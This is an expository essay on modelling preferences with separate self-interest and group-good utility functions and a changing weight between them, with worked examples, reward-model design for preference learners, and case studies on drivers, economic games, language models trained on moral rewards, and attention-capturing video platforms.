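Comparing private with observed choices might show how much giving comes from a wish to look good. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent when each dollar given cost them a dollar. In two studies they cite, in which not even the experimenter could link a gift to a giver, people gave 9.2 and 15 percent. If secrecy removes only the wish to look good, that wish accounts for roughly 8 to 14 points of the 23. This estimate is doubtful because elaborate secrecy may also change what people think the experiment is about, and because the studies used different people. Randomly assigning people from the same group to private or observed choices would solve only the second problem. The gifts people still make in secret could come from G or from warm glow.

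An experimenter could also let people choose their menu in advance. Someone who maximises a fixed S + λG never pays to remove an option, since she can always ignore it. Someone who pays to remove a selfish option probably expects to be tempted by it, and someone who pays to remove a generous one probably expects to feel ashamed of refusing it. To draw these conclusions, the experimenter must assume that people correctly predict their later choices and that choosing a menu does not itself tempt or shame them.

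Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) describe a preference that this kind of choice can't reveal. Suppose a woman would be happy for someone else to take money from a rival who is ahead of her, but would hate to take it herself. If an experimenter asks her whether to let the other person take it, her answer makes her responsible for the harm. Similarly, a donor who picks a menu without a generous option may feel that she has already refused to give.

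To test whether the weight on self-interest rises after a person gives, an experimenter can randomly choose whom to ask for a first gift, then compare how much people give later. Comparing people who gave last month with people who didn't would be misleading, because the givers were probably more generous to begin with. Forcing a random half to give may not work either, since they may not count a forced payment as a gift. Suppose the experimenter asks 100 people for $10 and 60 agree. A month later, he asks them and 100 others for a gift. Those he had asked before give $3.80 on average, and the others give $5. The earlier request reduced later gifts by $1.20 per person asked, or $2 for each person who gave.

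That last step assumes that the request had no effect on the 40 who refused, although guilt might have made them more generous. Attributing the whole $2 to W also requires that the first gift barely changed people's finances or their view of how much good another gift would do. If these assumptions hold, he has evidence that the weight changes, though a single function that includes past gifts would still fit.

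The most direct way to deal with the S + cG problem is to ask people separately what is best for them and what is best for everyone. The altruist in the first example would say that keeping the money is better for her by 6 points, while the egoist would say that giving it is better for her by 4. If both say that giving is better for everyone by 20, the altruist's decision to give implies that her λ is above 0.3. Choices with different gains and losses could narrow the range.

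This method assumes that people know what is good for them, report it honestly and use the points consistently. Some people will count being a decent person as part of what is best for them, which moves part of G back into S. The economist Bernheim warns of serious conceptual difficulties both in measuring well-being directly and in inferring it from choices. He and Antonio Rangel proposed defining welfare by choice. This avoids asking people how well off they are, but it gives up the distinction between the altruist and the egoist.

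An experimenter can at least check whether self-interest biases people's ratings of what is best for the group. He could raise a woman's own payoff by $10, leave everyone else's unchanged, and see how much her rating of what is best for everyone rises. In a town of a thousand people, it should barely rise. If each extra point of S adds 0.4 points to her rating of G, and her true λ is 0.5, an experimenter who takes her ratings at face value will estimate λ at 0.625 and think her more public-spirited than she is.

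## How would a preference learner with two utility functions be built?

Most preference learners that work from comparisons give each option one score. For example, a company training a chatbot shows people two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It then uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the last stage, which predicts words, with a stage that outputs a single number.

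A logistic formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the chance that a person chooses A over B:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

This formula has the same shape as the earlier one for voters who make mistakes. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

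For the donor who gives $50 in January and refuses in June, the best-fitting fixed gap in utility between giving and refusing is zero. Each choice then has a probability of 50 percent, and the two together have a probability of 25 percent.

### Two scores and a weight

A learner with two utility functions scores each option twice. The chance of choosing A over B becomes

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (G gap + W × S gap))).

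The G gap is A's score on G minus B's, and the S gap is the same difference for S. W, the weight on self-interest, can depend on the situation and on past gifts. β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher total.

Smith, from the fair-share example, is deciding whether to give the first unit of a fresh 100. Giving it adds 0.02 to G and takes 0.01 from S, and W is 1 plus 10 times the share of income he has already given. If β is 100 and he has given nothing before, the total gap is 100 × (0.02 − 1 × 0.01), or 1, so he gives with a chance of 73 percent. With the same S and G, the chance falls to 50 percent if he has already given 10 percent of his income, because W is then 2, and to 27 percent if he has given 20 percent, because W is then 3.

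If the donor is like Smith and has given 20 percent of her income by June, the probability that she gives in January and refuses in June is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent, instead of 25 percent. A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits its training data more closely, so the higher probability alone doesn't show that the second model is better. Designers have to compare the two models on choices they kept out of training.

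A learner rarely has enough of one person's choices to estimate her weights from scratch. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user a set of weights on several component scores, and split the weights into a part that all users share and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviations small unless the user's choices justify them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses a similar split for people's preferences among generated images. Its training alternates between fitting each person's weights with the scores fixed and improving the scores with the weights fixed. A learner with S and G could likewise start a new donor at the average donor's W and adjust her W as evidence came in.

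### What each combination rule changes

| Combination rule | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | One value of W per person |
| Changing weight | A formula for W, and a record of whatever it depends on, such as past gifts |
| Strict priority | A comparison on duty first, with S used only to break ties |
| Ranking of rankings | A further score for whole orderings, and a rule for which ordering the person acts on |
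| Costly self-control | A cost for each option that depends on the most tempting option available |

The first two rules fit the logistic formula without changes. Strict priority fits it badly, because under that rule even the smallest difference in duty should decide the choice, while the formula gives nearly even odds when the difference is small. A designer could instead assume that the person follows the rule except for occasional mistakes.

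Assuming the wrong rule for how people settle hard comparisons can make a preference learner less accurate. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model one person with several priorities, each with its own utility function and weight. They simulated people who settled hard comparisons by rules the learner was not built for, such as putting one priority first. The learner's accuracy fell a lot on some measures and modestly on others.

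If self-control is costly, the data must also include the options people turned down, because a learner needs them to detect how one option changes the odds between two others. A common extension of the logistic formula to longer menus makes each option's chance proportional to e raised to its score. If the scores are fixed, adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. In the earlier theft example, splitting the money scored 11 and keeping it scored 10, so the odds were 2.7 to 1 in favour of splitting. With fixed scores, those odds would stay the same when the man could also steal a wallet. With the cost of self-control, the score for splitting falls to 3 and the score for keeping falls to 6, so the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of keeping.

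### What a fixed weight gets wrong

Personalised reward models commonly give each person fixed weights. If Smith follows the fair-share rule, a fixed weight can match any one of his gifts but mispredict the others. From his gift of 8.3 out of 100, a learner would infer the fixed W of 1.83 used earlier, and would then predict that he keeps 91.7 whatever his income and gives away the rest.

| Situation | Gift predicted with W fixed at 1.83 | Gift under the fair-share rule |
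|---|---|---|
| Income 100, nothing given before | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Income 90, nothing given before | 0 | 6.1 |
| Income 200, nothing given before | 108.3 | 42.9 |
| Income 100, 5% already given | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Income 100, 10% already given | 8.3 | 0 |

A fixed weight can't fit both of Smith's gifts, even with more data. If the learner is trained on the gifts of 8.3 and 42.9, the single weight with the smallest squared error is 3.14, which correctly predicts the second gift but predicts zero for the first. A learner that allows W to rise linearly with the share given can match both. The ratio of G′ to S′ is 1.83 when Smith gives 8.3 percent of his income and 3.14 when he gives 21.4 percent. The line through those two points is Smith's rule, which starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 per percentage point.

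That calculation assumes the learner already has the correct S and G. A fixed weight would also fit both gifts if each unit did 42 percent less good when Smith had given 42.9 than when he had given 8.3. The learner therefore can't distinguish a rising weight from diminishing returns by varying Smith's income. His refusal to give after giving to an unrelated cause is better evidence of a rising weight, because the earlier gift shouldn't have made giving to this cause any less useful.

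A designer who doesn't want to assume a formula for W could let it drift over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes rewards as fixed features multiplied by weights that change from moment to moment, and applies this model to mouse behaviour. But the learner then has much more to estimate. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when rewards vary, the ambiguity can recur at every time step, and reduces it by assuming that rewards switch rarely or share a few features. Margolis's first rule is a stricter assumption of the same kind. If W is a straight line, the learner has to estimate only two numbers, however many months the data cover.

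### Training S and G separately

Choices alone can't show which score is S and which is G, just as they couldn't distinguish the altruist from the egoist who made the same choices. Eldagla and colleagues note that their component scores can be mixed and re-weighted in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction, so they interpret only the combined scores.

A penalty on large scores makes the learner settle on one answer, which may be wrong. The altruist lost 6 points of S by giving and gained 10 points of weighted G, so giving scored 4 points higher in total. If a designer penalises the squares of both parts equally, the penalty is smallest when the learner credits 2 points to each. The learner would then estimate that giving raised her S by 2 points, when it actually lowered it by 6.

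Training on the separate questions suggested earlier for experiments is safer. Answers about what is better for the person can train S, answers about what is better for everyone can train G, and real choices can then train W while S and G stay frozen. Without freezing, training on choices could move generosity back into S. Parts of this design already exist. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one output on pairwise choices and another on several separate ratings. *FaST* (2025) freezes its scores for individual features of an answer and learns only how much each user cares about each one.

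The wording of the questions also matters. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes experiments in which people judging moral dilemmas chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable", while people judging films chose the one they would rather watch. The film question measures something close to S. The dilemma question measures G only roughly, because an action can be understandable without being ethical, and ethical without benefiting the group, as in Etzioni's example of fasting.

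Separate questions also create a problem of scale. A logistic model assigns large gaps between scores to people who answer consistently and small gaps to people who waver. Suppose two women make the same choices between their own money and a playground for the town, but one is less sure what the town needs. If the less certain woman's G gaps are half as large, the learner halves her W to explain the same choices, which makes her look more public-spirited than the other woman. The designer could set the units by also asking how much money for the town would be as good as the playground.

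### Whose idea of the group?

Margolis's G is the group's good as the person sees it, so a learner meant to predict her choices should use her view, which may differ from the recipients'. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, cites evidence that people would rather give others a health treatment than cash. A donor like that might pay for a smoker's nicotine patches but refuse to send him the money, even if he would prefer it. If the designers built her G from the smoker's preferences, the learner would mispredict her gifts. They might still have good reason to use his preferences if they wanted the system to help him.

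The shared part of the weights in Eldagla and colleagues' model represents what users' preferences have in common, which may be purely selfish, so it is not G either. For example, everybody might want the last seat on the train for themselves.

G can also concern a pattern of decisions, which comparisons of two options at a time may miss. For example, a woman may want a council to divide ten road repairs equally between the north and south of a town. She can't answer a survey question about where one repair should go without knowing where the other nine are going. If she answers at random, the learner will infer that she doesn't care. Flanigan and Si show that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from such comparisons, even if the designer knows that they may exist. The designer can fix this by asking about whole plans or letting people state the principle directly.

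### A low weight or a mistaken belief?

A person who gives nothing may care very little about the group, or may think that the gift won't help. Suppose that a dollar given to a vaccination charity raises G by twice as much as it lowers S. One man knows this but has a W of 3. Another has a W of 1.5 but thinks that the charity wastes half its money, so he puts the ratio at 1. Both refuse to give, and a learner built on the assumption that they know the true ratio will estimate a W above 2 for each of them.

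If someone shows them good evidence that the charity wastes nothing, the second man will start giving and the first won't. A designer could also ask each man what he thinks a gift achieves and use the answer to calculate his G gap.

People may also change their behaviour because they are learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who acts badly at first and improves over time. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in some settings no guarantee is possible. Giving more weight to a donor's later choices seems sensible if she is learning about charities, but it would be misleading if her W had risen because she had already given a lot.

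A third explanation for a small gift is that the donor expects others to give less in response. *Optimal altruism in public good provision* presents a model in which altruists should almost always act more selfishly than they feel, because others contribute less when altruists contribute more. If a man expects other donors to cut their gifts by 60 cents for each dollar he gives, his dollar adds only 40 cents to the total. A ratio of 2 then falls to 0.8, and he would refuse to give even with a W of 1.

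### What should the system do with them?

A charity deciding whom to write to in June needs only a prediction, which it can get by putting S, G and W into the formula. For this purpose, the learner doesn't need to have labelled the two scores correctly, as long as their total is right.

The labels matter if the system acts for the person. A system that maximised Smith's S would give nothing, and one that maximised his G would give away all 100, because every unit given adds 0.02 to G. A system that used both functions with his own W would give 8.3, as he would. Copying his choices is a reasonable default, but it includes copying choices he regrets. An assistant for the driver who wishes he preferred the bus could reserve his usual parking space every morning, following the ordering he acts on instead of the one he thinks better.

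The system could also show the person the conflict and leave the decision to her. Flanigan and Si's model can detect a conflict that a single total would hide, because it adds up the evidence for and against an option separately. In an example where S and G each have a weight of one half, a man is considering taking in a refugee family, which is better on G by 0.8 and worse on S by 0.7. The evidence is 0.4 in favour and 0.35 against. He is also choosing between two kinds of envelope for a charity appeal, one of which is better on G by 0.1 and no different on S, so the evidence is 0.05 in favour and nothing against. The difference between the evidence for and against is 0.05 both times, so a logistic formula based on that difference gives each option a probability close to one half in both choices, even though he is torn about the family and barely cares about the envelopes.

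Flanigan and Si classify a case as indifference when there is little evidence either way, and as conflict when there is plenty on both sides and one side's lead is small in comparison. They also let people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. A system could use the same distinction to choose the envelopes itself but ask the person about the family.

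A learner should sometimes remain uncertain about a person's weights. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a range of plausible weights from a user's choices instead of a single best guess. In simulations that matched their model's assumptions, ranges designed to contain the true weight 90 percent of the time did so about 89 percent of the time, after as few as 10 comparisons. If the plausible values of W ran from 1 to 3, an assistant would have good reason to ask before giving away Smith's money. *From Weights to Words* puts the learned weights into ordinary language that users can correct.

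### Counting some people twice

Separate scores are especially useful when a system decides for several people at once. A single score learned from each person's choices already includes that person's concern for the others, so adding up these scores can count the same interests more than once.

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study only Alice would use and a lounge only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. These benefits total $300, which suggests they should take the flat, but both would be worse off if they split the extra rent. Each would pay $125 for a room worth $100 to them and, since they are fond of each other, would also be sorry about the other's $25 loss. The $300 includes their pleasure in each other's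 rooms but leaves out their displeasure at each other's rent.

Including the rent properly fixes that mistake, but another remains when one person is more altruistic than the other. Suppose a single concert ticket is worth 6 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. This time Alice values Bob's enjoyment half as much as her own, and Bob cares only about himself.

| Who gets the ticket | Alice's S | Bob's S | Alice's concern for Bob | Sum of S | Sum of everything |
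|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the system adds up everything, Bob gets the ticket, because his enjoyment counts once for him and half as much again through Alice's concern for him. Alice loses the ticket because she is kind, even though she would enjoy it more and would choose to keep it. If the system adds up only S, she gets it.

The effect could be large in practice. In a survey that Bergstrom cites, people in Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

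The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude what he called external preferences, those about what other people do or get. BLTC Research summarises his reason as avoiding double counting. Mori reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls individual sovereignty, the principle that society should follow a person's preference when a decision affects only that person's prospects. He proves that a society that respects this principle and is consistent about risk must maximise a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, where concern for others can influence only the weights. The proof assumes that people don't care how their own outcome compares with other people's, so it doesn't cover the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who always split the points equally.

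Bergstrom reports the objection that altruistic values are as legitimate as any others, and *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes economists who see little sense in designing policy as though everyone cared only about their own consumption. Ignoring altruism can also block changes that everybody wants. Suppose Alice is rich, Bob is poor, and she values a dollar's benefit to him at two dollars of her own. A ramp for his house costs $300 and is worth $200 to him. Their private values add up to less than the ramp costs, but if Alice pays for it, she gains the equivalent of $100 and Bob gets the ramp. She would do even better by giving him the $300. A sensible system might therefore add up S when it divides things among its users, but use both functions to check whether they would all agree to something else.

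### The case for one score with more inputs

A designer can get many of the same predictions from one score that takes the person's history and situation as inputs. The designer then doesn't have to decide what counts as self-interest, collect two sets of answers or guess the rule for combining them. A flexible program can learn from the data whether past gifts make people less generous or, as the blood donors' growing sense of duty might suggest, more generous.

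There is also some evidence that extra structure doesn't always improve accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues tested their model on two large collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers. In one, removing every user's personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and they found no reliable benefit from including the deviations in the other collection. Their method could find personal differences when they added strong ones to artificial data. This is only indirect evidence about S and G, because the model separates what users share from how they differ, not two motives within one person. But it is a good reason to try the simpler design first.

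A program given someone's history may not use it properly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that take a user's earlier comparisons as part of their input. They reversed the labels on those comparisons, so that every answer the user had liked appeared as rejected. About 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, because their accuracy in training was much lower without it, but they seem to have relied on cues such as the topics of earlier questions. The predictions of such a learner might depend on whether a donor received an appeal in January but not on whether she gave. Wang and colleagues' remedy uses the earlier comparisons to adjust a small set of internal weights for each user, and needs no second utility function. It was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the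 best existing methods.

Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, objects to single utility functions for a different reason. A chess player judges a position by several rough indicators, such as the number of pieces and the time left on the clock, and the trade-off between them changes with the position. Edmonds argues that a single function that depends so heavily on context is unlikely to explain or predict much. The objection is fair for a score with unlimited inputs, but it applies equally to a W that can depend on anything.

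Two functions are most likely to improve predictions when there is little data and the rule for W is roughly right. A learner trained on Smith's choices only at incomes near 100 can use the fair-share rule to predict a gift of 42.9 at 200, while a learner with a flexible single score has little basis for a prediction. If Smith really follows some other rule, the two-function learner's predictions may be badly wrong with no indication of the error. Designers could compare the two learners by training both on people's choices at one income level and testing them on the same people's choices after a pay rise.

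## What have learning systems with separate self and group terms shown?

Several systems combine a term for an agent's own interest with a term for other people's interests or for morality, but none predicts charitable gifts. Those that learn from people mostly predict how drivers behave in traffic. In two experiments with language models, the designers wrote both terms themselves.

### Drivers who let others in

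A driver joining a busy motorway needs a gap, and whether she gets one depends partly on how considerate the other drivers are. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this from the way people drove, so that a self-driving car could predict who would give way. They used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which is an angle, φ, and gave each driver the utility

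cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward.

A driver's reward depends on things like delay, comfort and the distance between cars. An angle describes how she weighs her own reward against the other driver's. At 0° she is selfish, at 45° she weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° she cares only about the other driver. W is the weight on her own reward divided by the weight on the other driver's, which is 1 at 45° and about 1.7 at 30°. A driver with a negative angle is competitive and wants the other driver to do worse.

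Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. To estimate a driver's angle, their program calculates how she would move at each possible angle and picks the one that best matches what she has done. It then uses that angle to predict her next movements. The researchers compared four models on 92 merges and measured each model's squared error in predicting the cars' positions, relative to the simplest model's error.

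| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the one angle that fits the merge best | 0.821 |
| Each driver's angle can change during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25 percent reduction in error, compares the last model with the first. The selfish model is a fairer baseline for judging the second term, because its drivers also respond to one another. Adding the other driver's reward to that model reduces the error by 13 percent with a fixed angle and by 20 percent with a changing one. Letting the angle change reduces the error by about 8 percent compared with the best fixed angle.

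This is good evidence that drivers behave as if other drivers' interests mattered to them. It is weaker evidence that the weight they give those interests changes, because the program keeps re-estimating the angle, and anything the reward functions leave out can show up as a change in it. A driver who brakes because she is afraid of a crash is protecting herself, but if the learned reward understates her fear, the program will attribute her braking to concern for the other driver. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already in the lane. They may have been, but a merging driver is running out of road, and if the reward function understates this, her hurry would look like competitiveness.

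In one merge, a driver on the motorway refuses to leave a gap, then drops back a few seconds later, and her estimated angle rises. Once the other car is in, she closes the gap and the estimate returns to selfish. Margolis's first rule would predict that return, since she has just given something up. But her driving no longer shows how considerate she is, because she has nobody left to let in. In a simulation where Schwarting and colleagues knew the true angle, the estimate drifted away from it once the two cars stopped affecting each other.

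A better test would be to watch drivers who meet a second merging car just after letting one in. They should be less willing to give way again under the fair-share rule, but equally willing with a fixed weight, as long as letting the second car in is no worse for them than the first and helps the other driver as much.

Some later researchers continued to infer the orientation of human drivers. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) weighs a driver's own reward against the average reward of the drivers around her. Because it uses an average, braking that saves a second for each of ten surrounding drivers counts the same as braking that saves a second for a lone surrounding driver. Under the social term that Edlin and colleagues gave their voters, the first would count ten times as much. *Smart prediction-planning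 algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes drivers' orientation in the measure used to train a prediction model.

Others used the angle to decide how the self-driving car should behave. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) considers only angles from 0° to 90°, so that the car will yield to pedestrians when necessary. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes social value orientation in the reward used to train a car to merge. A car built this way may be safer or more polite, but its behavior is not evidence about human motives.

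A stable weight should also help predict a person's behaviour in different kinds of traffic. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still lacked a measure of social preference that worked across traffic situations.

### Estimates from people playing games

Self-interest is easier to separate from morality in a game than in traffic, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. The economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had 112 people play prisoner's dilemmas and games of trust and bargaining with various payoffs. They estimated three numbers for a typical player. One was κ, the degree of morality of a homo moralis. The others were guilt, the utility she loses for each point she is ahead, and envy, the utility she loses for each point she is behind. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues,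 2025) gives the estimates as 0.10 for κ, 0.24 for guilt and 0.16 for envy.

In the earlier two-player game of keeping or contributing 100 points, a lone contributor got 80 and the other player got 180. The typical player's κ of 0.10 is below that game's threshold of 0.25, so it isn't enough on its own to make her contribute. With guilt and envy included, she scores the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Score |
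|---|---|
| Both contribute | 160 |
| She keeps her points and the other player contributes | 148 |
| Neither contributes | 100 |
| She contributes and the other player keeps his points | 72 |

This is Sen's assurance ordering, so she contributes if she expects the other player to. Without guilt, keeping her points while the other player contributed would score 172, and she would never contribute.

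The typical player is a simplification. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, the ratio of the gain from defecting against a cooperator to the partner's loss was about the same as it is here, and only 40 percent of people returned their partner's cooperation.

*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) cites this research and a 2020 study by Miettinen and colleagues as showing that preferences of the homo moralis kind give good predictions of choices outside the data used to estimate them. That is the right sort of test for a preference learner. But the three numbers stay fixed across games, so they can't be used to tell whether cooperating in one game makes a person less willing to cooperate in the next. They also rely on the assumption that a player's self-interest consists of her own points.

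### Training a language model on written rewards

Designers can write down moral preferences and train a language model to act on them, instead of inferring the preferences from people. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, where they trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. In the main experiments, the opponent was either a second model in training or a program that copied the model's last move. The table gives the results against the copying program.

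| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | To obey the rule almost always, and to cooperate in general |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the same penalty of 3 | To defect about half the time, but to avoid breaking the rule |

The last reward comes closest to modelling a person with both self-interest and a duty. Defecting always gains the model 1 point in the current round, so a penalty of 3 outweighs the gain. In this game, the fixed penalty therefore has the same effect as giving the duty strict priority. If defecting gained 5 points, the same reward would favour breaking the rule.

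The prompt asked the model to choose the action that would give it the highest score, so the moral rewards changed its behaviour even though the request was selfish. It is less clear what the model had learned. Tennant and colleagues tested this on four other games, with new labels for the actions. Training only on the penalty transferred well, and that model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on the players' total points cooperated in every game, including one where the players sometimes needed to defect to get the highest total. Cooperating had been the best way to raise the total during training, and the model seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total.

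The same habit also earned this model a good score by the other model's standard, since a player who never defects can't defect against a cooperator. A high score for following a moral rule in a new game is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. In another test, Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action labels used in training, and the model could not adjust, so at least part of what it had learned was about the labels rather than the payoffs.

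### Teaching a model two known utilities

Lu and colleagues used worked examples instead of rewards. They started with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which cooperated in nearly all their games whatever the payoffs. Telling it in the prompt to be selfish or moral didn't make it respond properly to incentives. (Not every model cooperates this much. Two small OpenAI models designed for reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved almost selfishly without any extra training.)

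Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 artificial prisoner's dilemmas with step-by-step solutions. One version learned from the solutions of a purely selfish player, and the other from those of a homo moralis with a κ of 0.5. They then used van Leeuwen and Alger's method to estimate guilt, envy and κ from each version's later choices. Lu's team knew which utilities it had tried to teach, so the estimates are a useful check on the method.

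| | Guilt | Envy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Selfish version, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish version, estimated | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Moral version, intended | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moral version, estimated | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

The moral version's κ came out fairly close to the intended value, but much of GPT-4o's guilt remained. The selfish version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17 instead of falling. Lu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act as she does. If she expects 50 points from an action, and would also get 50 if the other player did the same, her utility is 50 whatever her κ.

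But that explanation doesn't fit the selfish version very well. It always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemmas, yet it predicted that other players would do so only about half the time. Cooperating first was also against its interests. In one game, its stated beliefs implied an average of 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues think it may have learned this habit because cooperating first was the best move in many of the training examples. If so, the estimates of its morality may partly reflect this habit, just as errors in a public goods game can look like generosity.

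Lu and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other settings. In one test, they asked the models to imagine riding in a self-driving car that might have to choose between its passengers and 20 pedestrians. The models rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy each of two cars, one that would save as many lives as possible and one that would protect its passengers at all costs.

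| | Life-saving car, with a relative | Life-saving car, with a coworker | Protective car, with a relative | Protective car, with a coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Selfish version | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

The selfish version expressed almost no willingness to buy the protective car, though a purely selfish buyer, who is a passenger in every case, should want it. Lu and colleagues nevertheless consider its answers consistent with self-interest, because its willingness to buy the life-saving car fell when a relative was on board. The moral version treated relatives and coworkers alike, as Lu and colleagues expected, but its answers about the life-saving car were close to those GPT-4o gave before training.

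In the other test, two models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Selfish sellers in this market would charge 1.47 in a single round, and sellers who maximised their joint profit would charge 1.93. The selfish versions charged around 1.47 on average when the prompt encouraged competition, and more when it encouraged them to protect long-run profits. The moral versions charged less than the selfish ones under both prompts, and often slightly less than 1.47 under the competitive one. Lu and colleagues see this as a possible way to reduce collusion between pricing programs.

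The moral utility implies higher prices, although lower ones may well be good for customers. A homo moralis seller who cares about profit considers what she would earn if her rival charged the same price, which gives her a reason to charge more. With the experiment's demand formula and a κ of 0.5, two such sellers would settle on a price of about 1.71. The moral version may have learned a broader idea of good behaviour that includes treating customers well, or its low prices may have another cause. It is hard to tell with only three runs for each pairing and prompt.

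### Users with an impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply a two-self model to online platforms. Both selves are concerned with the user's own life, so neither is a group-minded self (G). The paper is still relevant because it shows how a platform that learns one score from behaviour can harm a user it is trying to please. The model is theoretical, and they did not fit it to user data.

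A user watches a series of videos. If a video appeals to her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self benefits from the videos until she has had enough, after which more videos only waste her time. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform, knowing that she may end up watching for longer than she wants.

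In an example with invented numbers, each video a user wants is worth 1.5 to her reflective self and takes time worth 1. At first she wants ten videos on average, and her impulsive self keeps her watching after half of all videos, so on average she watches one more than she wants. Her net gain is 10 × 0.5 − 1, or 4. The platform can then change its videos in several ways.

| Change | Videos per visit | Unwanted videos | Net gain from a visit |
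|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| More satisfying videos, so she wants 12.5 | 13.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| More tempting videos, which keep her watching 78% of the time | 13.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting videos, which keep her watching 90% of the time | 19 | 9 | −4 |

Making videos more satisfying or more tempting can lengthen a user's visits by the same amount, but the first change makes her better off and the second makes her worse off. A platform that assumes people want whatever they watch would count both changes as improvements. If it then makes the videos even more tempting, she stops visiting altogether because she expects visiting to leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

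They suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform learn what kind of content it has. In their model, how often a user chooses to visit would be one sign, because only her reflective self decides whether to visit. If her visits become longer but less frequent, a platform that wants to make her happy should be concerned.

Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and sometimes happier. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that platforms put advertising revenue ahead of their users. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. That seems reasonable for someone who regrets a wasted evening, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer can't infer this sort of assumption from behaviour alone.

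### The cases side by side

A weighted sum of self and group terms is still a single function, so outperforming a purely selfish model is little evidence that people have two separate utility functions. A stronger baseline would be a flexible single function that takes the same information about other people as inputs.

| Case | Functions | Combination rule | Where the functions came from | Did it beat a one-function baseline? |
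|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarting and colleagues | Two: a driver's own reward and the other driver's | A weight that is either fixed or re-estimated during the merge | Learned from people's driving, as was the weight | It beat a selfish model, but they reported no test against a flexible one |
| Van Leeuwen and Alger | Two: own points, and own points if the other player did the same, with adjustments for guilt and envy | Fixed weights | Written by economists, who estimated the weights from people's choices | It reportedly predicts new choices well |
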